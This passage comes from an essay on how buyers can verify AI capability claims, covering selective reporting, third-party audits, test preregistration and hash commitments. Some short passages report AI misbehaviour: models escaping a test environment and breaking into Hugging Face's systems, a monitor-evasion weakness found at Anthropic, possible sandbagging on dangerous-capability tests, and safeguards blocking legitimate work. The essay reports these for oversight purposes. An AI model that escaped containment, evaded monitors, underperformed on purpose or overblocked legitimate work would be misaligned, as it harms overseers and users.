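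Cost is a better excuse for a university than for a large laboratory. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that running a full agent benchmark can cost thousands of dollars per model, so some researchers run only part of it. That is very little money for a company preparing a huge stock offering. A laboratory that uses a smaller set of tasks can say how it chose them.

Safety is a good reason to withhold some details, since a sample question about biological weapons or a full description of the prompts might help an attacker. Reed and colleagues suggest removing the most sensitive parts, such as the name of a pathogen, or letting an independent reviewer see everything and confirm publicly that the testing was sound. Safety does not explain why a developer would leave out the number of questions or the margin of error.

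The best evidence of concealment is a link between which results a laboratory omits and how the model performed. Suppose a laboratory reported 15 tests for its last model but only 12 for the new one, and outsiders later run all 15. If the laboratory chose which tests to omit without regard to the results, the chance that the missing three were the three with the worst scores would be 1 in 455. If the missing three were instead the ones with the most alarming results for safety, that would suggest the laboratory was hiding how capable the model is.

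Internal records would provide stronger evidence. They could show whether the laboratory had already seen the score when it decided to drop a test, and whether it applied the same rule to earlier models. Outsiders rarely see these records.

### When laboratories publish bad news

Laboratories also publish results that make them look bad. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's loss figures show little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) used the same figures to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Outsiders could not have seen either pattern if OpenAI had published only its latest figure.

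Admitting bad results should make a laboratory's other claims more believable, but how much more depends on how many bad results it had in total. Suppose a candid laboratory publishes every bad result and a selective one publishes a quarter of them. If journalists independently discover four bad results, a candid laboratory is 256 times as likely as a selective one to have already published all four. If a laboratory publishes four bad results and nobody knows the total, the evidence is much weaker, because a selective laboratory with 16 bad results would also be expected to publish four.

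When an AI lab admits a safety concern, the admission can also be good news for investors, because it implies that the lab's models are powerful. Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on superintelligence in an essay covered by *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The Rupture Brief reports that they also described pausing work on their top models in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". Their account of the pause both admits a concern and implies that the models are powerful, as does OpenAI's statement that Astra's hacking ability is "critical".

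Such admissions make a laboratory's safety reports more credible, but they do little to support a claim that its model is the best at legal work or programming. Disclosing a failure that matters to customers is better evidence that the laboratory is candid about its product. For example, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and stop it, which a company trying only to attract customers would have preferred not to mention.

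## When does a third-party evaluation add information?

A third-party evaluator is a body other than the seller or buyer that tests a system or checks a claim. It can fill some of the gaps in a laboratory's own reports, but its work adds information only if it measures something buyers didn't already know and if they would have heard about a bad result as well as a good one. Whether they would have heard about a bad result depends mostly on who hires the evaluator and who controls the report.

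### Four services that people call an audit

Suppose a developer tries ten versions of a model on a 200-question test and announces the best score, 80%. It could then hire an outsider to do any of four things, and might call any of them an audit.

| Service | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run a new test | Whether the model does well on questions the developer didn't choose | How many attempts produced the 80% |
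| Repeat the developer's test | Whether the score comes out near 80% again | Whether the model saw the questions in training |
| Check the developer's records | That there were ten versions, and how the other nine scored | Results the developer didn't record or hand over |
| Certify a procedure | That the developer followed its written rules | Whether the rules are any good |

If the ten versions were equally good, luck could make the best score as much as 4 points too high on average. Repeating the test would remove most of that error, but certifying the procedure would not if the developer's rules let it announce the best of ten scores.

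How much a third-party evaluation adds depends on what the outsider checks. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's proofs, while the Olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's. The gold medal threshold was exactly 35, so one generous mark could have turned a silver into a gold. But OpenAI also published its proofs, so any mathematician could mark them again, and official marking would have added little.

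The organisers said they could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped. Official marking therefore established that the proofs were correct, but not how the companies had produced them. A company that marked its own work could also have withheld a poor score.

### A new test that changed the ranking

A new test is most useful when it measures something existing tests miss. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for these benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI instead tests models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judges the results by the standards it applies to its staff. In the October 2026 round, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra,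 both scored 65%.

In November, Hong (2026) reported on six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task.

A buyer who had seen only the index would have thought the two models were interchangeable. The 17-point gap may not hold at a law firm or a hospital, because one organisation chose the tasks and graded the answers. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so Epoch has good reason to grade by hand.

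### Why a certifier may reveal very little

Even an evaluator that can discover a lot may choose to publish almost none of it. In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999), Alessandro Lizzeri showed that a certifier with no competitors may do best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard.

Suppose the value of products to a buyer is spread evenly between $0 and $100. Each seller knows its own product's value. Buyers can see which products have a certificate, and they pay what they expect a product to be worth.

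If the certifier publishes each product's exact value, its fee works like the disclosure cost discussed earlier, and only sellers whose products are worth more than twice the fee will pay it. The certifier earns the most by charging $25. Half the sellers pay, so it earns an average of $12.50 per seller in the market.

Now suppose the certifier fails only products worth less than $1, and reveals nothing else:

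1. Buyers expect every product that can pass to have a certificate, so they pay $50.50 for a certified product, the average value of all those that pass.
2. They assume that a product without a certificate would fail, and pay $0.50 for it.
3. A certificate therefore raises a seller's price by $50, whether the product is worth $2 or $100.
4. The certifier can charge $49, and every seller that can pass will pay.

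Buyers learn almost nothing. The certifier now earns about $48.50 per seller, nearly four times as much as before, and the seller of the best product keeps $1.50.

This works only if buyers expect sellers to get certified. If no seller did, buyers would pay $50 for any product and wouldn't hold a missing certificate against it. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) points out that Lizzeri's sellers also know their own quality from the start. If they didn't, and buyers could see who had taken the test, the certifier would earn nothing, because such sellers have no reason to test, as explained earlier. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

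A certifier may also reveal more when sellers can test in secret and hide the results. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who sells reports on whether land is stable enough to build on. Suppose the land has a 75% chance of being stable, and is worth $400,000 if it is and nothing if it isn't. Builders who expect no report pay $300,000. An owner who secretly bought a report could show it if it was good and hide it otherwise, gaining $75,000 on average. The engineer can therefore be sure of selling a report at any price below that.

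The engineer can earn more by splitting the report in two. Suppose the land is unstable only if it has both sinkholes and soil that is too loose, and each problem has a 50% chance. The engineer sells a separate report on each for just under $50,000. If builders expect the owner to have bought no reports, buying one gains the owner $50,000 on average. If they expect the owner to have bought one, showing none lowers the price to $200,000, and buying the second gains another $50,000. The owner always buys both, so the engineer earns almost $100,000 and builders can learn whether the land is stable.

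A less precise certificate can inform buyers better than an exact one because more sellers may apply for it. Suppose certification costs $40 in the earlier market. With exact grades, only sellers of products worth more than $80 would apply, and buyers could not tell the other 80% of products apart. With a pass mark at $50, certified products would sell for $75 and others for $25, so every seller above $50 would apply. Richard Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen develop this argument in *Coarse Grades*.

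American household appliances can carry two energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star label means only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives exact figures. Sellers with middling products can't avoid a compulsory label, so exact figures don't drive them away. Certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, which test products that manufacturers submit voluntarily, typically keep exact results confidential. Buyers of AI should likewise expect less detail from a voluntary certificate than from a compulsory test.

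### Shopping for a favourable rating

Competition between evaluators can make published ratings less reliable if a seller can collect several ratings privately and publish only the best. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp modelled this in 2009, after many highly rated mortgage securities had failed. Every rating agency in their model is honest and right on average, so the bias comes entirely from the seller's choice of which rating to publish.

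The best-of-*N* formula used earlier for investment funds gives the size of the bias. If evaluators' errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of three scores will be about 4.2 points too high on average. For a simpler product with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of three will be only 0.8 points too high. Sellers therefore gain most from shopping for evaluators when a product is hard to evaluate.

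Buyers could correct for a seller publishing only its most favorable evaluation if they knew how many evaluators it had consulted, but in Skreta and Veldkamp's model they do not account for this selection. AI agents are hard to evaluate consistently, and two reports on nominally the same model differed by ten points. An agent developer could therefore gain a lot by shopping for a favorable evaluation.

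Paying evaluators in advance helps, because they no longer have to please the seller to get paid. New York's attorney general reached such an agreement with credit rating agencies in 2008. But advance payment doesn't stop a seller from hiding a disappointing rating.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

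These safeguards did not work well. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, usually less than it would have cost to take all the measurements. Some auditors were evidently making up readings.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the researchers worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of the factories for a two-year trial of new rules:

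- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Toward the end of the trial, the colleges also re-tested some factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the re-tests found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit. The new rules reduced these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

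Pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the worst polluters cut their emissions. Factories had good reason to take an honest report seriously, since the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them in the year before the study.

Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution under the new rules. Replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones therefore cannot explain the whole improvement, and the incentives were a large part of the problem.

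Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The changes probably depend on each other. Re-tests would do little if factories could still hire the most lenient auditor, and random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. Some false reporting continued even under the new rules. Auditors reported 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-tests.

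### Who should pay and choose AI evaluators?

AI developers usually decide whether to have an outside evaluation and who will do it, much as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes stronger terms for evaluators who work inside a developer's offices. The paper is mainly about the safety of AI systems that developers use internally, but most of the terms would also suit an evaluation of capability.

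The proposal would bar evaluators from having significant commercial ties to the developer or receiving payment that depends on the result. They would also have to disclose conflicts of interest, and might have to wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed. These rules remove the most obvious temptations. But an evaluator on a flat fee may still soften a report to get the next contract, and Gujarat's limit on consecutive audits did not prevent false readings.

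To copy the Gujarat system more closely, AI developers could pay into a common fund that an independent body would use to assign evaluators and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. Assigning evaluators would be hard at the moment because there are so few qualified ones. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but the nonprofit METR took part in both of the embedded assessments that Charnock and colleagues describe, so there may be hardly anyone else to assign. Repeating some of the tests would be easier to introduce.

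Payment by sellers also has an advantage. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, argue that certification makes a market more transparent when sellers buy it than when buyers do, because buyers can draw conclusions from a seller's decision to go without. A common fund could preserve this benefit if each developer still had to decide publicly whether to be evaluated.

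Developers can also influence results by choosing when an evaluation happens. If they arrange one only when they expect to do well, even an honest evaluator's reports will be too favourable on average. A fixed schedule prevents this, although it gives developers time to prepare.

### What does the evaluator need to see?

Most outside evaluators have used frontier models only through an external interface, often just before release. That access lets them check how many legal questions a model answers correctly, but not how many versions the developer tried or whether the developer's internal safeguards work.

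In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. The evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses. For example, changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity so that the monitors ignored it. METR said some of the weaknesses would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

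In July and August, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. What they found therefore deserves more confidence than the absence of other findings.

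Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, and requiring the developer to explain any refusal. Evaluators could then report the refusals, so readers would know where the developer might be hiding something.

### Who controls the report?

An evaluator could publish anything from a detailed report to nothing at all. Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of disclosure:

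| What the evaluator publishes | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that an evaluation took place |
| A notice | The developer's name, the purpose and the dates, but no findings |
| A summary report | The scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations |
| A detailed report | All of this, plus the methods, evidence, reasoning and open questions |

They recommend a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely make it look bad. The evaluator would say whether the removed material affected the conclusions.

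Recent agreements gave developers more control. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report on its incident, except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. A broader METR report, which covered the work at Anthropic, left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

Some agreements may include an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings but still requires a public notice that the evaluation took place. Suppose half of all developers commission an evaluation, and 30% of those developers block the findings. Without notices, 65% of developers would appear to have no evaluation, and only 23% of them would be hiding one, so outsiders would learn little from a developer's silence. With notices, outsiders could identify the 15% of developers that had blocked their findings.

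A developer might block a report for a legitimate security reason, so a blocked report does not prove the findings were bad. But the developer would at least have to explain itself, as vendors did when they withdrew from Vals AI's first legal test. Customers might also make the opposite mistake, seeing a notice and assuming the developer passed.

### Government tests and legal duties

A government agency doesn't need a developer's fees, and the developer can't replace it with a more lenient one. But an agency may keep its findings secret because they could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. If a developer then announces that a government has tested its model, buyers learn only that a test took place.

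Buyers would learn slightly more if the agency could stop a release. If it blocked the most dangerous 5% of models, buyers would know that any released model was in the other 95%, which is about as informative as Lizzeri's minimal certificate. Agencies can publish more than this, as the British and American AI safety institutes did in November 2024 when they released a joint report on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

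Some rules now require outside evaluation. In the European Union, companies that sign the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, with some exceptions. Illinois' SB 315, passed in 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The developers must also hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with the law.

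Both sets of rules cover serious risks, so they do little to help a buyer who wants to know whether a model is good at legal research. The Illinois audit checks compliance, so a developer could pass it while making an exaggerated claim about its product. The developer also hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment.

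## What changes when tests are registered before the results are known?

An outside evaluator can report only on the tests it knows about. A prospective registry publicly lists tests before anyone knows their results, so buyers can see which results are due. Medicine has had a large one since 2000. AI has nothing as comprehensive, although a few recent tests follow similar rules.

### How registration exposes missing tests

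Suppose a company compares its system with a rival's on 20 independent tests, and the two systems are equally good. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing an advantage, the chance that at least one will do so is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The company can advertise that test and say nothing about the other 19. If it had registered all 20, buyers would see one success in 20 tests, the number expected by chance. If the company's system were really better, and each test had an 80% chance of detecting the advantage, about 16 would succeed.

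In Dye's model, a seller with a bad result can withhold it and pass for a seller with no result. Registration also prevents this, because everyone knows a result was due.

Fixing the measure of success in advance matters even when there is only one test. A company that measures accuracy, speed, cost, citations and user satisfaction has five chances to find an advantage. If the measures are independent and each has a 5% chance of showing a false advantage, a system with no real advantage will appear better on at least one 23% of the time. If the company registers accuracy as the main measure beforehand, it has only one chance.

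### What happened in medicine

A 1997 US law created the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, but many researchers did not use it until leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication. For trials that began after 1 July 2005, the journals required registration before the first patient enrolled. Deborah Zarin and colleagues counted 13,153 registered studies in May 2005 and 22,714 in October, a rise of 73%. About a quarter of the new entries from companies left the main measure of success blank, so those entries committed the companies to very little in advance.

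*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measure of success. Only 2 of the 25 published later (8%) did. Investigators had registered all the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

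Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If their investigators had been free to present that measure as the main one, about half of the later trials could have reported success, close to the earlier rate.

This comparison cannot show that registration caused the fall, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Other changes around 2000 could also explain it. Ordinary heart care improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute became more involved in running trials. A switch to tougher comparison treatments is a less likely cause, because about 60% of the trials in each period used a placebo.

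The dates of the trials are another reason for caution. Twelve of the 25 later trials started before the 1997 law, so their investigators could not have registered them on ClinicalTrials.gov when they began. Thirteen were published before 2005, so the editors' rule does not explain their results.

Registration does less good if nobody compares the entry with the published paper. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials published in five leading medical journals in late 2015 and found discrepancies that called for a correction letter in 58. On average, investigators added about five outcomes per paper without disclosing that they had not specified them in advance.

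Researchers also often fail to post results. US law requires them to post results from many trials on the registry, normally within a year of completion. In 2020, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Goldacre found that of 4,209 trials with results due, 41% had results posted on time and 64% had them posted either on time or late. Regulators could impose large daily fines but had not done so. The registry still let outsiders count the missing results.

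### Why psychology's results differ

Some psychology journals publish registered reports, which they accept or reject based on the study's plan, before the results are known. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 of these with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers had been true, studies with the conventional 80% chance of detecting an effect would have supported only about 80% of them. Selective reporting therefore probably explains part of the gap, though researchers may also use registered reports for riskier ideas.

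Preregistration, in which researchers file a plan but no journal promises to publish the result, has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related ones that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results. Researchers could still choose not to submit a failed study, and journals could still reject it.

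These findings suggest that someone should check that each plan in an AI registry is specific, and that the results should be published whatever they are.

### What an AI test entry should contain

Suppose a company sells software that reviews contracts. On 1 March it registers three tests of version 4.2, including one of redlining, or marking up changes to a contract. The entry for that test might look like this:

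| Field | Entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 4.2, as sold to customers on 1 March | Testing a special version, or the best of many |
| Task set | 200 new contracts, which the company has not seen | Choosing tasks after seeing the scores |
| Attempts allowed | One per contract | Reporting the best of ten |
| Tools and compute | No web search; at most $5 per contract | Winning with resources customers won't have |
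| Scoring rule | Pass at 160 correct; a blank answer counts as wrong | Moving the pass mark or dropping hard cases |
| Evaluator | A named law school, paid in advance | Replacing a strict marker with a lenient one |
| Publication date | 1 June, including partial results if the test stops early | Delaying or burying a bad result |

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows why the budget matters. It tested five AI models on 68 mathematical conjectures, giving each model one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra resolved two within these limits, and the other models resolved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but that attempt cost $405. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers had metered its spending at another model's lower prices. They left the third success out of the score and reported it separately. Without a budget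 set in advance, they would have had to decide whether to count it after seeing that it succeeded.

A developer may prefer a low score on tests of dangerous abilities, and a limit on attempts does not stop it from making a half-hearted effort. The registration for these tests should also set a minimum number of attempts and describe how hard the testers will try to get the model to succeed.

Reed and colleagues want developers to register in advance an "indicative" set of results that would suggest a substantial increase in risk. This would fill a gap they found in all three safety reports. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, but they wanted a clearer statement of how the results would combine. Their proposal would let developers revise their interpretation as they learn more. A developer could therefore explain away a bad result, but readers would see that its interpretation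 had changed.

Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards framework also includes preregistration, but the cards themselves mainly record what developers publish after a test. Separate preregistration systems record commitments made beforehand. A developer that wants to keep its plans secret could register a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes the content of the plans without revealing it.

### From entry to published result

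On 1 June, the registry shows the results of the company's three tests:

| Test | Registered pass mark | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding clauses | 180 of 200 | 186 of 200 | Passed |
| Redlining | 160 of 200 | 142 of 200 | Failed |
| French contracts | 160 of 200 | 39 of the first 60 | Abandoned |

Without a registry, the company could have advertised 93% accuracy at finding clauses and left out the other two tests. It can still advertise the 93%, but a law firm that mainly needs redlining can see in the registry that the software failed the redlining test.

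The company says it abandoned the French test because the evaluator ran out of French-speaking lawyers. That may be true, but software that is right 80% of the time would get 39 or fewer of the first 60 contracts right only about once in 200 tries. Unless those 60 were unusually hard, the software would probably have failed. If the rules had not required partial results, buyers would know only that one of the three tests had no result, and they would have to judge the company's explanation without seeing how the software had done so far.

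In July the company releases version 4.3 and registers another redlining test. A pass would be good news, but buyers would see that it was the second attempt. They would also want to know whether the new test used new contracts, since the company could have trained version 4.3 on the old ones.

### Tests on sealed problems

First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, has moved towards this kind of system over three rounds in 2026. For the first round, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten research questions whose answers the mathematicians knew but had not published. They put the answers online in encrypted form and revealed them on 13 February, after people had spent about a week trying to answer the questions with AI.

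In *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, Moskowitz reports that AI systems solved at least six of the ten problems. But some solutions were almost impossible to check, and it was often unclear how much people had helped. According to an account quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, one attempt used several versions of a model during its training, and people sometimes suggested that it retry promising strategies. A correct answer produced this way does not show what one fixed model can do alone.

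The organisers ran the second round themselves, under rules described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Each system had to use publicly available models and answer ten problems within 24 hours, with no human help. Two or three expert referees marked each solution without knowing which system had produced it. Entrants had to let the organisers publish all outputs, logs and code on 10 June, so no entrant could hide a poor score as vendors could in Vals AI's legal tests.

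The published results include technical failures. One system has a blank for Problem 6. Another team reported that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted parts of its run, but its poor results still appear.

The people who wrote the problems also registered statements about how hard the problems were and how they had solved them. Richard Schwartz wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. Three of the four systems solved his problem, but all three followed the outline of a paper he had already published. His statement helped readers see that the systems had adapted a known argument, which is useful but less impressive than finding a new one.

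First Proof (2026) introduced negative marks for wrong answers in the third round, to encourage systems to leave blank any problem they could not solve. The table combines its results with the fuller scores in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

| System | Correct solutions out of ten |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
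| MerLean | 4 |
| Anthropic's Siege | 3 |
| Humanize | 0 |

Siege submitted answers to only five of the ten problems. An advertisement could truthfully say that 60% of its answers were right and leave out the other five problems, but the chart in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) marks those with dashed outlines. Declining to answer is often better than giving a wrong proof, so buyers should see both the percentage of answers that were right and the number of problems left unanswered.

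ProofCouncil, which uses several models including Astra, cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for Astra alone. The size of its advantage is less clear, because a system that solves 70% of such problems would get at least nine out of ten right about 15% of the time. First Proof plans another round for January 2027, and results from several rounds would give a better comparison.

These tests cover only systems that teams entered and the organisers accepted. Moskowitz reports that in the second round the organisers turned down offers to test companies' internal models because they wanted to inform people about publicly available ones. First Proof therefore provides little evidence about models that laboratories have not released, and none about tests that companies ran privately.

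### When models change every week

A registered result may be out of date by the time it appears. One solution is to register a procedure for testing a future model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers who use language models in their studies finish their design on current models, then run it on the first suitable model released after registration. They can't have adjusted their prompts to get a particular answer from a model that had not yet been released.

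Thomas and colleagues tried this with two tasks where they knew the truth. In one, models had to identify AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, which the researchers presumed were all human-written. In the other, models judged which of two days' meals contained fewer calories, and the second day should have been chosen half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, the effect disappeared on the next model 74% of the time in the first task and 73% in the second.

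They also registered the experiment itself in March 2026. Seven combinations had produced a false effect on the previous model, and six of them did not produce one on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterwards.

Luck may explain part of this. In the calorie task, a model showed a false effect if it chose the second day at least 53% of the time. With 100 pairs of days, a model that guessed at random would reach that threshold in about 31% of tests, and the effect would then usually disappear in the next test. This is not a serious objection to the method, because a registry is meant to catch lucky results as well as deliberate manipulation.

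The method works less well for an AI developer, because the developer controls the next model and can train it for the registered test. The test would need new tasks as well as a new model. A developer that updates its product every week could register one test for the version on sale on the first day of each quarter. Customers would not get a score for every update, but the developer could not delay the test until it had an unusually good version.

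### Trial runs, leaks and exploratory work

A company can secretly run a test before registering it. If it tries 20 tests on a system with no advantage and registers one that the system passed, the system may get the same score again on the same questions. On an independent set of new questions, the system would have only a 5% chance of another false success. Sealed problems therefore prevent much of the harm from trial runs, as do live forecasting questions whose answers do not yet exist.

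*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) used timestamped commitments to register its plans, but three of them came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results. The paper discloses this and says that only its own logs show the plans came first. Even a timestamp from a month earlier would prove only that the plan existed by then, and someone could already have run the test.

Sealed questions can leak. First Proof's organisers tried roughly 20 candidate questions on AI models before choosing the first ten. They opted out of having their data used for training, but Google still kept the chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. For the second round, they used only services that retained no data, so they could not try the problems on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was not available on those terms.

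Trying questions on models in advance can also make a test harder than ordinary work. None of the models the organisers tried beforehand solved any of the ten problems in the second round, so scores on those problems do not show what share of all research problems AI can solve.

Someone may also have legitimate access to sealed questions. Abouzaid and colleagues note that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, an earlier set of private mathematics problems, and has access to some of its problems and solutions. A registry entry should therefore list who has seen the tasks. Once a test is over, the organisers can publish the questions so that others can check the marking, but then they need new ones, and running another round takes a lot of work. The second round of First Proof needed 30 referees and unpublished results from ten groups of mathematicians.

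Registration could slow research if it covered every test. Developers run huge numbers of small tests while building a model, and listing them all would make the useful ones hard to find. A sensible rule would require registration only for tests a company plans to use as evidence for a public capability claim. Researchers could still publish an unexpected finding if they labelled it as exploratory, as *FrontierMath Erdős* did with its third success. They could then register a new test to see whether the finding holds up.

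### If weak sellers stay out

A voluntary registry can be useful even if most weak vendors never join, but it takes time to reveal much about them. Suppose 40 of 100 AI vendors are good, and at first ten good vendors and no weak ones join. Buyers can trust the members, but 30 of the 90 vendors outside are good too. A vendor outside the registry still has a 33% chance of being good, compared with 40% for vendors overall.

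Later, 30 good vendors and 6 weak ones have joined the registry. A member now has an 83% chance of being good, and a vendor outside has a 16% chance. Staying out has become a bad sign, although ten good vendors still have reasons to do it. Only buyers who know the registry exists can use that sign.

The jump in medical registrations in 2005 suggests that a registry grows much faster when organizations that registrants depend on require it, as journals did for medical researchers. AI vendors need large customers, so a group of hospitals could agree to consider a performance figure only if it came with a registry entry. Leaderboards could also require an entry before listing a model.

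Vendors might still register only tests they expect to pass. Passing an easy test is evidence of a modest ability, but a vendor that passed ten easy tests may look better than one that passed six out of ten hard tests. The hospitals could prevent this by choosing the tasks and the pass mark themselves, and asking every vendor to register for the same test.

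## How can a capability claim be verified when the evidence stays secret?

A registry works only if the seller can eventually publish its results, but some evidence of AI capability is dangerous to publish. If a model finds a security flaw in a web browser, for example, a detailed report could help criminals exploit it. Cryptography offers two partial solutions. A developer can lock in the content of a secret document now and reveal it later, or it can prove one specific fact about the document without revealing the document.

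### How a hash fixes a document

A cryptographic commitment usually relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short code called a hash. It works like this:

1. The developer writes a document, such as a report on a security flaw, and adds a long string of random characters.
2. It runs the document through the hash function and publishes the hash.
3. Months later, it publishes the document.
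4. Anyone can run the document through the same function. If the hashes match, the document has not changed since the developer published the hash.

Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the document. The random characters protect a document that is easy to guess. Without them, if the document contained only a test score out of 100, a rival could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched.

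Changing a single letter produces a completely different hash. With SHA3-224, the function discussed below, a cheat would need about 2¹¹² attempts to find two documents with the same hash, far more than any existing computer could make.

### Anthropic's 15 hashes

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release and gave access to only about 50 organisations.

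In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported for Anthropic that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. Over 99% of everything it had found was still unpatched, so they described most of their examples only in general terms. They also published SHA-3 hashes of 15 documents, a mix of reports and working attacks. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 90 plus 45 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software.

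Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic has met this deadline, because they don't know when it reported each flaw. If it had reported them all by 7 April, the last deadline would have been 20 August, but it was still reporting some of them when the post appeared. On 17 July the post still showed all 15 hashes.

By November, Anthropic (2026) had published details of several flaws that resemble ones for which it had published hashes in April, including one in virtual-machine software and one in the checking of security certificates. But it listed them in a new ledger that uses a different type of hash, so readers can't match them with the April hashes. To keep its promise, Anthropic has to publish the original documents, and the ledger doesn't record how many of the 15 it has published.

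In other ways, the ledger is better than the original list. On 2 November it had 7,349 entries. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, and the software's maintainers had patched 629 of them. In *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, even if it withdraws the finding. Outsiders can therefore count the commitments that Anthropic has not opened.

Anthropic takes the "date committed" in the ledger from its own records, and that date can be earlier than when it computed the hash. An outsider should therefore rely only on the date when the hash first appeared in public.

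### Critics of the ledger

Patrick Garrity, who works for a company that sells data on software flaws, has checked the ledger several times. In June, his *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* identified ten findings that Anthropic had not revealed after more than 90 days. Anthropic says in one part of its policy that it aims to share details after 90 days or when a patch appears, whichever comes first. In another, it says that it generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The ten findings were late under the first rule, but not necessarily under the 135-day limit in the April post.

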